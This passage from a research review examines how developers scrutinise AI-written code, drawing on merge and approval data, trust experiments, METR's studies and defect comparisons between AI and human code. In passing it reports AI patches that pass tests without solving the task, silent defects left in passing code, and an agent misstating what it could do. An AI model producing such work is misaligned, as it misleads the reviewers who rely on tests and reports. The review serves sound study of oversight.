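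The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions and objected to 26% of the correct ones. In the signal detection model, these rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about 0.3, which means the programmers were poor at telling correct assertions from wrong ones and leaned towards accepting them. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI's suggestions, or that proving a statement wrong may be harder than confirming it.

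Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted how accurate people were. But experts could still be more suspicious than novices and raise more false alarms with the same overall accuracy. Programmers with the same sensitivity and the opposite leaning (c = −0.3) would catch about 74% of the wrong assertions and object to about 51% of the correct ones, and their overall accuracy would still be about 61%.

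Years of experience didn't clearly predict detection in the experiments on steered attention either. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, more experienced developers were more confident in their reviews but no more likely to report the planted problems. More specific habits sometimes predicted detection. Braz and colleagues found that people who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to spot the logged password. In one of the two changes that Spadini and colleagues used, frequent reviewers were more likely to find the null bug.

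A reasonable interpretation is that detection depends on knowledge and habits suited to the particular defect, which years of work measure only crudely. Differences between the experiments could also explain the mixed results. Self-rated proficiency differs from experience, and an "advanced" participant in a group with an average age of 25 may have had little practice reviewing other people's code.

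### Habit, over-reliance and lack of knowledge

Reviewers' habit of looking for other things has the best experimental support as a reason for missed defects. In the clearest case, the logged password, a one-line request raised detection from 3% to 46%. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so differences in knowledge can't explain the increase. This is selective scrutiny, but it comes from what reviewers normally think their job involves. Distrust of AI might strengthen the habit or disrupt it.

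Over-reliance describes much of what happened with the coding agent. People accepted defective code after little or generic checking and felt sure of it, but their reasons varied. One participant understood the expected output but not all of the code, and so relied on the tests. Another thought redoing the work would take too long. A third put in less effort because the stakes seemed low. The first needed more knowledge, the second more time, and the third a better reason to care. Extra suspicion alone might have helped only the third.

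Lack of time is harder to assess. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, but finding and repairing a defect takes time, and participants decided when to stop. Braz and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence. People who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, but there was no clear link between time and finding MD5. Extra time may help reviewers find a fault they would recognise on sight, but may do little for those who believe that MD5 is safe.

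Distrust of AI may narrow what reviewers look for, but these experiments provide little evidence that it does. None of them selected participants for their distrust of AI or compared distrustful with trusting reviewers of the same AI-written code. They do suggest how such narrowing could happen, because they show that reviewers' attention is easy to direct. The test-first experiment also shows that directing attention can have drawbacks.

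### An experiment still to run

A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 on reviews of AI-written code found none that measured all of expertise, prior distrust, detection of different kinds of defect, and false alarms. Several address some of these. Khojah and colleagues planted both logic faults and quality problems in code labelled as AI-written but did not score who found them. Singh and colleagues scored right and wrong decisions but did not separate them by kind of defect.

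*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reuses code with planted bugs from earlier experiments by Spadini and colleagues and adds an AI-written sample with no planted bugs. Its research questions concern the ratings that reviewers gave. These ratings depended on the code author's stated seniority but not on whether the author had disclosed using AI. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), the code author's stated experience affected where participants looked but had no measurable effect on how well they reviewed, at least in a sample of 37.

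Measuring reviewers' trust in an AI tool would not be enough to show whether they follow its advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants decided whether to follow an AI tool's advice to accept or reject a code change. Their stated trust in the tool did not correlate with how often they followed it, and the explanations that earned the most trust led participants to reject its advice more often.

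*The Vibe-Check Protocol* (2026) proposes testing programming students on AI code with planted vulnerabilities and combining their hits and false alarms into a sensitivity score, d'. Researchers could use the same method to study selective scrutiny by calculating d' separately for logic, design and security defects.

The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose distrust lowers the detection of design errors from 77% to 69%, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who concentrates on logic. If each reviewer sees one design error, an experimenter needs about 480 distrustful and 480 trusting reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The groups that Spadini and colleagues compared had about 20 people each. Planting several design errors per reviewer would reduce the number of reviewers needed, but each reviewer would have to read more code, and tired reviewers miss defects whether or not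 they trust the AI.

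## Evidence from working developers and real projects

Experimenters struggle to recruit enough reviewers, but GitHub has public records of a vast number of real reviews. These records show who commented on a change, what they wrote and whether the project merged it. They rarely show whether the code was correct, so researchers can use them to describe how people treat AI-written code but need other methods to find out how well people judge it.

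### Merge rates for agents and people

Much of this research uses a dataset called AIDev. Li, Zhang and Hassan built the first version by searching GitHub for signs of five coding agents, such as bot accounts, branch names and lines crediting Claude as a co-author (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). The dataset has since grown to 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, each of which holds a project's code and its history (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow.

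The selection ends in July 2025, so it covers agents much weaker than today's, and OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of the pull requests. The search also finds only agents that leave a trace, so researchers will count AI-written code as human if developers paste it into their own pull requests, which makes any comparison between the two less reliable.

In the first version of the data, projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones from the same popular repositories. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Watanabe and colleagues, which found a similar gap between pull requests created with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and human ones from the same authors and projects. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a comparison in which projects accepted pull requests from Claude and Codex more often than human ones.

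*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that projects had rejected 39% of 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars. This rate does not establish under-reliance, because a rejection is a false alarm only if the code has no real defect, and nobody checked the rejected code independently.

Projects also reject sound code for good reasons. If an agent correctly fixes a bug that a colleague fixed yesterday, the maintainer should close the agent's pull request. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that Ehsani and colleagues labelled rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that the main reasons for rejection included duplication, failing builds or tests, and abandonment by reviewers. *VeeReview* (2026) reports another group's finding that projects had rejected 46% of agents' proposed fixes. That group sorted 306 unmerged fixes by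 14 reasons, which included faults in the implementation, problems of relevance, and problems with the AI provider.

### Tasks, size and the merge button

Agents and people also do different work. Suppose reviewers merge 90% of documentation changes and 60% of bug fixes, whoever wrote them. If documentation makes up 60% of the human changes but only 20% of the agents', and the rest are bug fixes, reviewers would merge 78% of the human changes and 66% of the agents', a gap of 12 percentage points without any bias.

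The mix of tasks in AIDev varies a lot, even between agents. Figures in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) imply that bug fixes made up about 40% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests but only 20% of Codex's. This is partly because people use the tools differently. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers assign Copilot a reported issue to work on, while Devin, another agent, can explore the code and select tasks itself.

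Projects also merge larger changes less often, and some teams set a size limit. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 online posts about low-quality AI output in software development. One developer described a team whose six reviewers faced 30 pull requests a day, and another described a team that refuses to review pull requests of 500 lines or more. Such a limit excludes code regardless of whether it works.

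Projects also differ in who is allowed to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives a striking example from Airbyte, an open-source tool for moving data:

| Airbyte | Human pull requests | Agent pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 162 | 169 |
| Approved by a third party | 17 (10%) | 72 (43%) |
| Merged | 152 (94%) | 71 (42%) |

Airbyte's developers strongly preferred human code when judged by merge rates, but preferred the agents' code when judged by third-party approvals. Human authors had merged most of their own pull requests without anyone's approval, which the agents generally could not do.

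Approval rates are more relevant to how reviewers behave. In a broader sample of changes meant to make software faster, third parties approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the human ones from the same set of repositories. Once approved, both kinds were equally likely to be merged, so the gap arose at review. But reviewers may have approved fewer of the agents' changes because those changes were worse.

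The same data contain a hint of calibrated trust. When a bot account had opened the pull request, projects with a good track record with an agent accepted more of its changes. Reviewers may have learned how far to trust the agent, or maintainers may have learned which jobs to give it. Past experience also matters when the submitter is a person. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant predictors of merging for both human and agent changes.

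### Pull requests that nobody else reviews

Many AI-written pull requests get no review, so distrust cannot narrow how they are reviewed. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that in AIDev's selection of popular repositories, only 39.7% of agents' pull requests drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. Some of those responses came from machines. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents did most of the reviewing of AI-generated pull requests. When people took part, they often gave the agent further instructions instead of evaluating the code.

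This seems to conflict with the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which most reviewers trusted AI pull requests less than human ones. One explanation is that the developer who launched the agent had already checked the code. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through that developer's account, so the developer might read every line in an editor and merge the change without leaving a record of a review.

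Counting the developer who invoked an agent as a reviewer can reverse a study's conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests had been examined only by that developer, compared with 21.5% of human pull requests examined only by their author. Agents' changes therefore receive more independent review than human ones if the invoking developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

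In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review also fell quickly, from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written pull requests. Figures from AIDev are therefore a poor guide to what projects do now.

### The topics of review comments

Comments are the closest thing in these records to evidence of what reviewers look for. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. People reviewed agents' code, the case of interest here, in only 6,519 of them. People reviewed human code in 116,874, and in most of the conversations an AI was reviewing human code.

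Conversations in which people reviewed agents' code had 11.8% more comments, or roughly one extra comment for every five conversations. This is weak evidence of closer scrutiny because the count includes the agent's replies. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to split up its pull request. The agent offered to create a second one, then said it couldn't, and they spent much of the exchange sorting out the confusion.

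Comments on agents' code were also less likely to lead straight to a change. A related change reached the merged code without further exchange with an AI in 47.6% of conversations about human code and 17.5% of those about agents' code. But about two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued with replies from an AI, and the 17.5% excludes changes made after those replies. A conversation also counted as having no change if the project closed the pull request, so the low figure may partly reflect abandoned work rather than bad comments.

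Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort the first comment in each conversation by topic. A researcher's labels for 383 comments agreed closely with the model's. The table shows the topics most relevant to narrowing. The first row covers all comments, and the other two cover comments about defects.

| Topic | On human code | On agents' code |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to understand the change | 31% | 17% |
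| Logic errors | 16% | 9% |
| Other functional defects | 43% | 54% |

Logic errors made up a smaller share of reviewers' comments on agents' code than on human code, whereas we would expect a larger share if distrust made reviewers concentrate on logic. The two kinds of defect together accounted for 59% of comments on human code and 63% on agents' code, so the overall focus on faulty behaviour hardly differed. Clarity, style and structure still accounted for about half of the comments on each kind of code.

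These results count against a strong form of the narrowing claim, but not decisively. Reviewers' comments depend on what is wrong with the code as well as what reviewers look for. Reviewers who searched twice as hard for logic errors would still report fewer of them if agents made far fewer. The differences between types of defect were small by the researchers' own statistical measure.

The drop in questions is easier to interpret. It fits what Rahman and colleagues' respondents said, that they asked for clarification less often when AI had written the code. Reviewers of agents' code were also more likely to suggest a change without asking a question or explaining a weakness (32.6% of comments, compared with 11.7% for human code). Reviewers may see little point in questioning or teaching an agent. But questions can expose a misunderstood requirement, so a reviewer who stops asking them may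 lose a way of finding faults.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

Distrust may also wear off. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The overall share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code fell by 22% between each reviewer's first tenth of reviews and their last.

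In January 2025, reviewers in these repositories approved agents' pull requests less often than human ones, by 30.7% to 37.8%. By June, they approved agents' pull requests about ten points more often. They had not become more lenient in general. Any initial distrust had apparently gone or no longer affected their decisions.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers got used to agents' code and inspected it less. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also produce this pattern, since it gives reviewers less to comment on. All the agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

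The approval rate also depends on how many times a reviewer comments before approving, because most of the reviews only left comments. A pull request approved after three such reviews has an approval rate of 25%, while one approved after a single such review has a rate of 50%. A rising rate may therefore partly mean that agents needed fewer rounds of correction.

Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time the pull request spent in a queue, so it doesn't show that people read more carefully. Lighter reviews are compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that fewer merged changes went unreviewed, because a project can start requiring a human review for every agent pull request while its reviewers put less effort into each one.

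### Experienced developers using AI on their own projects

A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a closer view of experts handling AI output, although it was designed to measure productivity. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which of them they could use AI for. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now long out of date.

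Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings showed that on tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

These developers rejected most of what the AI wrote, even though they expected it to help. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Their low acceptance rate illustrates why researchers shouldn't use acceptance to measure trust.

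The developers' rejection of AI outputs doesn't show under-reliance, because nobody assessed the rejected outputs. A developer who requests three versions of a function and keeps the best will reject two-thirds of them without misjudging any. Some rejections probably reflected knowledge that the AI lacked. Developers said it didn't use their projects' unwritten context, and it slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. The finished pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, which suggests that the developers' clean-up brought the AI's code up to their projects' usual standard.

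The slowdown may well have disappeared since. In an update, METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or a small slowdown.

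METR considers the new data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI, and METR believes the true speed-up was larger. For the study of distrust, the bias is the reverse of the usual one, because the developers who rely most on AI drop out and the remaining sample is more sceptical than developers in general. The update has no new figures on how much AI output developers accepted or how long they spent checking it.

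### Maintainers judging patches without knowing the author

A second study by METR comes closest to measuring how often experts reject acceptable code. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches, or sets of code changes, that AI models had written for real issues in those projects. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The study concerns patches that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark.

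The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written for the same kinds of issue and that the projects had already merged. The review was nominally blind, since METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches but not which ones. The maintainers could still have guessed, because they might have remembered a patch their own project had merged, and AI-written code often has recognisable patterns.

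The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, even though their own projects had already merged all of them. With so few patches, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 46%. Most of the objections seem to have been minor, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready.

This 32% is a rough estimate of ordinary over-rejection, which can happen without any distrust of AI. It may be too high because some of the old patches may contain real defects that the original reviewers missed, and because projects' standards change. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and METR paid bonuses for reviews that other maintainers rated highly, which may have encouraged them to find fault. The estimate may be too low if the maintainers recognised some patches and approved them without careful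 review.

Maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR divides such figures by the 68% baseline for human patches and concludes that about half of the test-passing AI patches would not be good enough to merge. If exactly 50 of 100 AI patches meet the standard of the human ones, and maintainers reject 32% of those and all of the rest, they will accept 34 patches and reject 66. About a quarter of the rejections (16 of 66) will then be ordinary over-rejection.

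This calculation assumes that maintainers were no harsher on acceptable AI code than on acceptable human code. If they recognised AI-written patches and judged them more strictly, more of the 66 rejections would be false alarms. To measure any extra strictness, METR would need to show maintainers the same patches with different labels. The human patches had also already been reviewed and revised, while each AI model had only one attempt, so the gap in acceptance isn't an equal comparison of AI and human programmers.

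The reasons for rejection suggest that these experts looked for a fairly wide range of problems. They rejected AI patches for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the project and for failing to solve the problem. Many more patches passed the tests with Claude 4 Opus than with its predecessor, but maintainers rejected most of the additional ones for poor code quality. METR recorded only the main reason for each rejection and had no list of known defects, so the results don't show what the maintainers overlooked.

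### Passing tests and other shortcuts

Maintainers found patches that had passed the tests but didn't solve the problem, which makes it worrying that some experienced developers treat a pass as proof. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. They described four shortcuts for checking an agent's finished work:

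- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary or its stated reasons for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One participant said that, with sufficiently good tests, developers could treat the source code as a black box and never read it. Several acknowledged that this depends on the quality of the tests. In the experiment with silent defects, participants left most of those defects in code that passed the required checks, which shows the danger of this approach. Rahman and colleagues' respondents were more cautious about trusting passing tests, but the two groups may differ in how much they rely on agents.

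The developers read code more closely when the stakes were higher. When an agent added to a large existing system, one developer reviewed its code more strictly than a person's, and another read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Hardly any of them were this careful with prototypes, and one was happy to let the agent "run wild" on code intended only for a demonstration. This selective scrutiny makes sense as long as prototypes are not later turned into products.

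The fourth shortcut, checking unfamiliar code the least, makes less sense. Participants took it because they didn't know enough to judge the code. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit". An expert's distrust may therefore help catch errors in familiar code but provide almost no protection against errors in unfamiliar code. Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although agents trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

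The 17 participants were keen users, and 12 of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, who list Microsoft as their employer. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews did not measure how common each shortcut is or how often it lets a defect through.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

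A reviewer can also check the code thoroughly but overlook what the agent did while writing it. An agent may ask for permission to run a command, read a file or install software. A command could delete data, and reading a file could expose a password, without either appearing in the diff.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they review generated code and approve agent actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Their careful review of code did not extend to every type of agent action, which a study that looked only at comments on code would miss.

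One type of action is a low bar for this figure, and it may be reasonable to approve requests to read ordinary project files without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This could mean that awareness of risk does little to make people careful, but heavy users may also hear about more incidents and face more requests. Wu and colleagues used a convenience sample, recruited mostly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had answered too quickly.

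Usage records suggest that experts move from approving each step an agent takes to watching for trouble and stepping in. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let the agent proceed without asking for approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often.

Interruptions may have risen partly because of how approval works. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. Experienced users are also those who chose to keep using the tool, and they may give it harder tasks. The records can't show whether they interrupted at the right moments or missed actions that a step-by-step check would have caught.

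Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they intervened when agents misunderstood the task, took an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. Developers can often spot these problems without tracing the code's logic. By contrast, participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched agents work, perhaps because their tasks were small and finished quickly.

### A theory built from practitioners' opinions

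Many developers believe that scepticism makes them better reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues included this belief in a larger theory of how coding agents affect code review. They gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label passages in a sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the ideas were related. The theory has 26 concepts and 67 relationships between them.

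One proposition is that scepticism towards AI code leads to deeper reviews, which are more effective but slower. One developer in the sample treats AI code like the work of an overconfident junior colleague and reads every line as a puzzle. Another proposition is that clean, professional-looking code makes reviewers less careful, and that scepticism can counteract this. Together, the two propositions plausibly explain how distrust might help.

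Developers' opinions can't establish that scepticism about AI makes them better reviewers. Reviewers know about the defects they caught but usually not the ones they missed, so a sceptic who finds five logic errors and overlooks two design faults will remember a successful review. They may also never learn that an objection was a false alarm if the author changes the code to end the argument. Cause could also run the other way, since developers who are good at finding bugs may become sceptical because they find so many.

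These problems remain even with thousands of texts, because writers repeat one another, and their agreement adds little evidence if they all lack the same information. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and include companies promoting their own products, and that AI may have written some of the texts. They present the theory as a proposal for others to test.

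Their concept of review depth covers both how much attention reviewers give and how many problems they look for, so a test for narrowing would also need to separate the two.

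## The defects AI-written code contains and the defects reviewers expect

Selective scrutiny does little harm if reviewers look for the kinds of defect the code contains. Concentrating on logic, for example, is a good use of time if AI-written code mostly has logic errors, but not if it mostly has security holes. To judge reviewers' expectations, we need to know what kinds of defect AI-written code contains and how they compare with those in human-written code.

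### Half a million functions written by people and by AI

In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori started with 507,044 Python and Java functions that people had written for open-source projects. Each came with a docstring, a short description of what the function does. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, three AI models far weaker than today's, wrote their own versions from these descriptions.

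The researchers then ran static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. They removed the rules about style and documentation, leaving 350 for Python and 226 for Java. To compare the two languages, they sorted the rules with Orthogonal Defect Classification, which groups defects by the kind of change that would fix them. An "assignment" defect, for instance, needs a change to how a variable gets its value, and a "checking" defect needs a better test of inputs or errors. They used a separate scanner, Semgrep, to look for security weaknesses.

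*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added 280,518 functions in C, with gpt-oss-20B, a small open OpenAI model, in place of GPT-3.5. Its defect and security counts for Python and Java are the same as in the earlier paper, so it does not independently confirm that paper's findings. The table shows the share of functions with at least one warning.

| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
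|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings, Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| General warnings, Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| General warnings, C | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Security warnings, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Security warnings, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Security warnings, C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

For general warnings, the choice of model mattered more than whether the author was human. But in Python and Java, all three models produced more functions with security warnings than people did, although Qwen produced only very slightly more in Python. In C there was no consistent gap, and human code had the most high-severity warnings, at 13,565, compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models.

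The kinds of warning also differed. In Java, the most common warning about human code concerned excessive branching, while the models more often left in unused inputs and debugging messages. In Python, the scanner reported 13,419 possible command injections in GPT-3.5's code and 2,243 in human code. A command injection lets an attacker run commands on the computer through the program's inputs. In C, the models produced fewer possible buffer overflows than people did, but more race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of events.

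### Why a warning is not a confirmed bug

These counts can be misleading. A single Pylint rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 general warnings about human Python code. The rule warns when code uses a part of an object that has a name starting with an underscore, which by convention marks the part as internal. Cotroneo and colleagues note that open-source developers often do this on purpose.

Removing the underscore rule, which often flags intentional code, can reverse whether human Python or GPT-3.5's looks cleaner. Human functions averaged 12.8 lines and GPT-3.5's 6.8, so a rough calculation gives 118 warnings per thousand lines of human code and 95 for GPT-3.5. Without the rule, the figures are 62 and 92.

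Improta and colleagues inspected a random sample of warnings and found no rule that was systematically wrong, but they did not estimate how many warnings were false alarms. They argue that false alarms mostly cancel out when the same tool checks every author's code in the same language. This holds only if the authors write code in similar ways, and the researchers acknowledge that the underscore rule is a possible exception.

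The tools also miss faults because they don't establish whether a function does what its description says. Improta and colleagues state that they did not measure correctness. Even in the "algorithm" category, the most common warnings for human Java code concern complicated branching and inefficient loops rather than wrong answers. Code that rounds a page count down and loses the last item would probably trigger no warning, because the line is ordinary Python. These two papers therefore provide very little evidence about logic errors.

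A trivial warning may still be a sign of a serious fault. Qwen's Python code had 213,264 warnings for unused inputs, while human code had about 27,000. The researchers had given Qwen the list of inputs from the human version, so an unused input may correspond to something the human function did and Qwen's did not. Improta and colleagues believe the models' functions are short partly because the models leave out error handling and unusual cases. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the size and structure of the code.

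### A newer model on difficult tasks

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. For each task, the model wrote one version of a function without access to the surrounding project.

Much of the older pattern had disappeared. Claude's functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The tools gave 933 general warnings about Claude's code and 947 about the human code, in similar categories. A reviewer who learned from older models to expect short, formulaic functions full of unused inputs would now look for the wrong thing.

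The security gap remained, with the scanner finding possible weaknesses in 30% of Claude's functions and 23% of the human ones. The difference was clearest in Python, at 28.0% and 15.5%. The scanner gave high-severity warnings for 15 of Claude's 200 Python functions and 3 of the human ones, and command injection was again among the main causes.

The choice of tasks probably put Claude at a disadvantage. The researchers drew them from a benchmark that included a task only if at least two of the older models had each triggered three or more warnings on it, with some type of warning in common. The benchmark had no such requirement for human code. If AI models share weaknesses, these tasks will exaggerate the difference between AI and human code, and on 63% of them Claude triggered a type of warning that the older models had shared. Similar totals for general warnings are therefore a good result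 for Claude, and the security gap may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

A coding agent may do even better, because it can read the rest of the project, run tests and scanners, and revise its work before anyone reviews it. But it also makes larger changes, which can cause faults that aren't visible in any single function. Improta and colleagues cite a large study of AI-authored commits in real projects, which found that a substantial share of the problems AI introduced remained unfixed. Their own test of Claude is the best evidence here about a recent model, but it does not measure the defects in current agents' pull requests.

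### What earlier studies reported

Studies that run the code can detect the logic errors that static analysis misses. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed research on the subject and later extended their search to June 2026, which brought the total to 126 studies. They classified each reported bug by how it showed itself:

- 83% of the studies reported functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing. Errors of meaning or logic were the most common kind.
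- 59% reported "stability" bugs, a broad group that includes crashes, slow code and poor maintainability.
- 48% reported syntax bugs, which break the rules of the programming language.

These are percentages of studies, not bugs. A study that found one logic error and 500 badly structured functions would add one to each of the first two groups. The percentages also depend on what researchers looked for. About 39% of the studies detected bugs by running the code, which can reveal wrong output but not a confusing design. Gao and colleagues also excluded studies mainly about security, so their review can't show how security compares with the other categories.

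Most of the evidence concerns older systems and small problems. GPT models appeared in 85% of the studies and Claude models in fewer than 10%. Half of the studies used public datasets such as HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Such exercises don't belong to a larger project, so they can't show whether an AI follows a project's unwritten rules.

The review describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax bugs the easiest to fix. They had more trouble diagnosing misunderstood requirements, unconfirmed assumptions and missed edge cases. This supports having tools check the syntax and people check whether the code meets the requirement.

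### Whether other developers can extend the code

Many reviewers believe that AI-written code is hard to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this belief with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistance and some without. In the second, new participants each built on a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without AI. If AI had made the code harder to understand or change, the participants who inherited AI-assisted code should have taken longer.

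The developers who took over AI-assisted code were slightly faster, although the difference could be due to chance. Their code also scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, which lowers a file's rating for each of more than 25 signs of poor structure. That difference was statistically significant only when the first developer habitually used AI. Borg works at CodeScene, the company behind CodeHealth, but the time measurements don't depend on the CodeHealth score.

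This counts against the belief that AI assistance generally makes code harder for the next person to extend. But a small slowdown could have gone undetected, and one follow-up task can't show what happens after years of changes. Borg and colleagues recommend studying code bloat and developers' weaker understanding of code they did not write.

The experiment took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used code completion and chat. None handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, so a developer always guided the work. The maintainers in METR's study, by contrast, judged patches that AI models had written alone, and often rejected them for poor code quality. The two results are compatible because developers in the experiment may have cleaned up the AI's code, and because a patch can break a project's conventions without slowing down the next developer.

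### Comparing expectations with the evidence

The table compares this evidence with the reasons Rahman and colleagues collected from the 158 reviewers who found AI pull requests harder to approve. "Not measured" means that no defect study in this section measured that class separately.

| Defect class | How common in AI-written code | Reviewers who named it | Whether tests or tools catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
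| Logic | No reliable rate, but studies report it often | 29.1% | Partly: tests catch only the cases they cover |
| Missing project context | Not measured | 40.5% | Partly: tests may reveal broken code elsewhere, but not a broken unwritten rule |
| Security | Warnings in 6–20% of older models' functions; more than human code in Python and Java, no consistent gap in C | 9.5% | Partly: scanners catch known patterns, but can easily miss an absent permission check |
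| Duplication and design | Duplication across a project not measured; older models' functions were shorter and simpler than human ones | 27.2% | Partly: tools flag complicated functions, but people must judge whether a design suits the project |
| Style | Not measured, because the researchers removed the style rules | No separate figure | Mostly: tools can check formatting and naming |

The two middle columns are not on the same scale, because reviewers may name a fault for being serious or hard to check rather than common. We can therefore use them to judge whether reviewers worry about the right faults, but not whether they worry the right amount.

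The reviewers' concern about logic seems justified. Logic errors are among the most frequently reported bugs, and METR's maintainers found patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Concern about missing context is reasonable too, since the same maintainers rejected some patches for breaking other parts of the project, but there is no rate to compare with the 40.5%. Some reviewers complained that AI sees only a small part of the system, which is less true of an agent that can search the whole project.

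Suspicion is most likely to cause false alarms when a reviewer treats ordinary complexity as a sign of careless AI. On tasks chosen because older models did badly on them, the tools found general faults in about 65% of Claude's functions and 64% of human-written ones. Given those figures, a reviewer has little reason to accept weaker evidence for a structural objection to a function because AI wrote it. There is also little reason to reject AI-assisted code merely because it might be hard to maintain. The evidence doesn't rule out duplication or poor design across a whole project, so suspicion there may still be justified.

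Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, change size influenced initial trust in AI pull requests for 58% and in human ones for 45%. A large change is harder to review whoever wrote it, but a short one is not necessarily safe. If AI code is short because it lacks a check, reading every line carefully may not reveal the omission, so the reviewer has to compare the code with the requirement.

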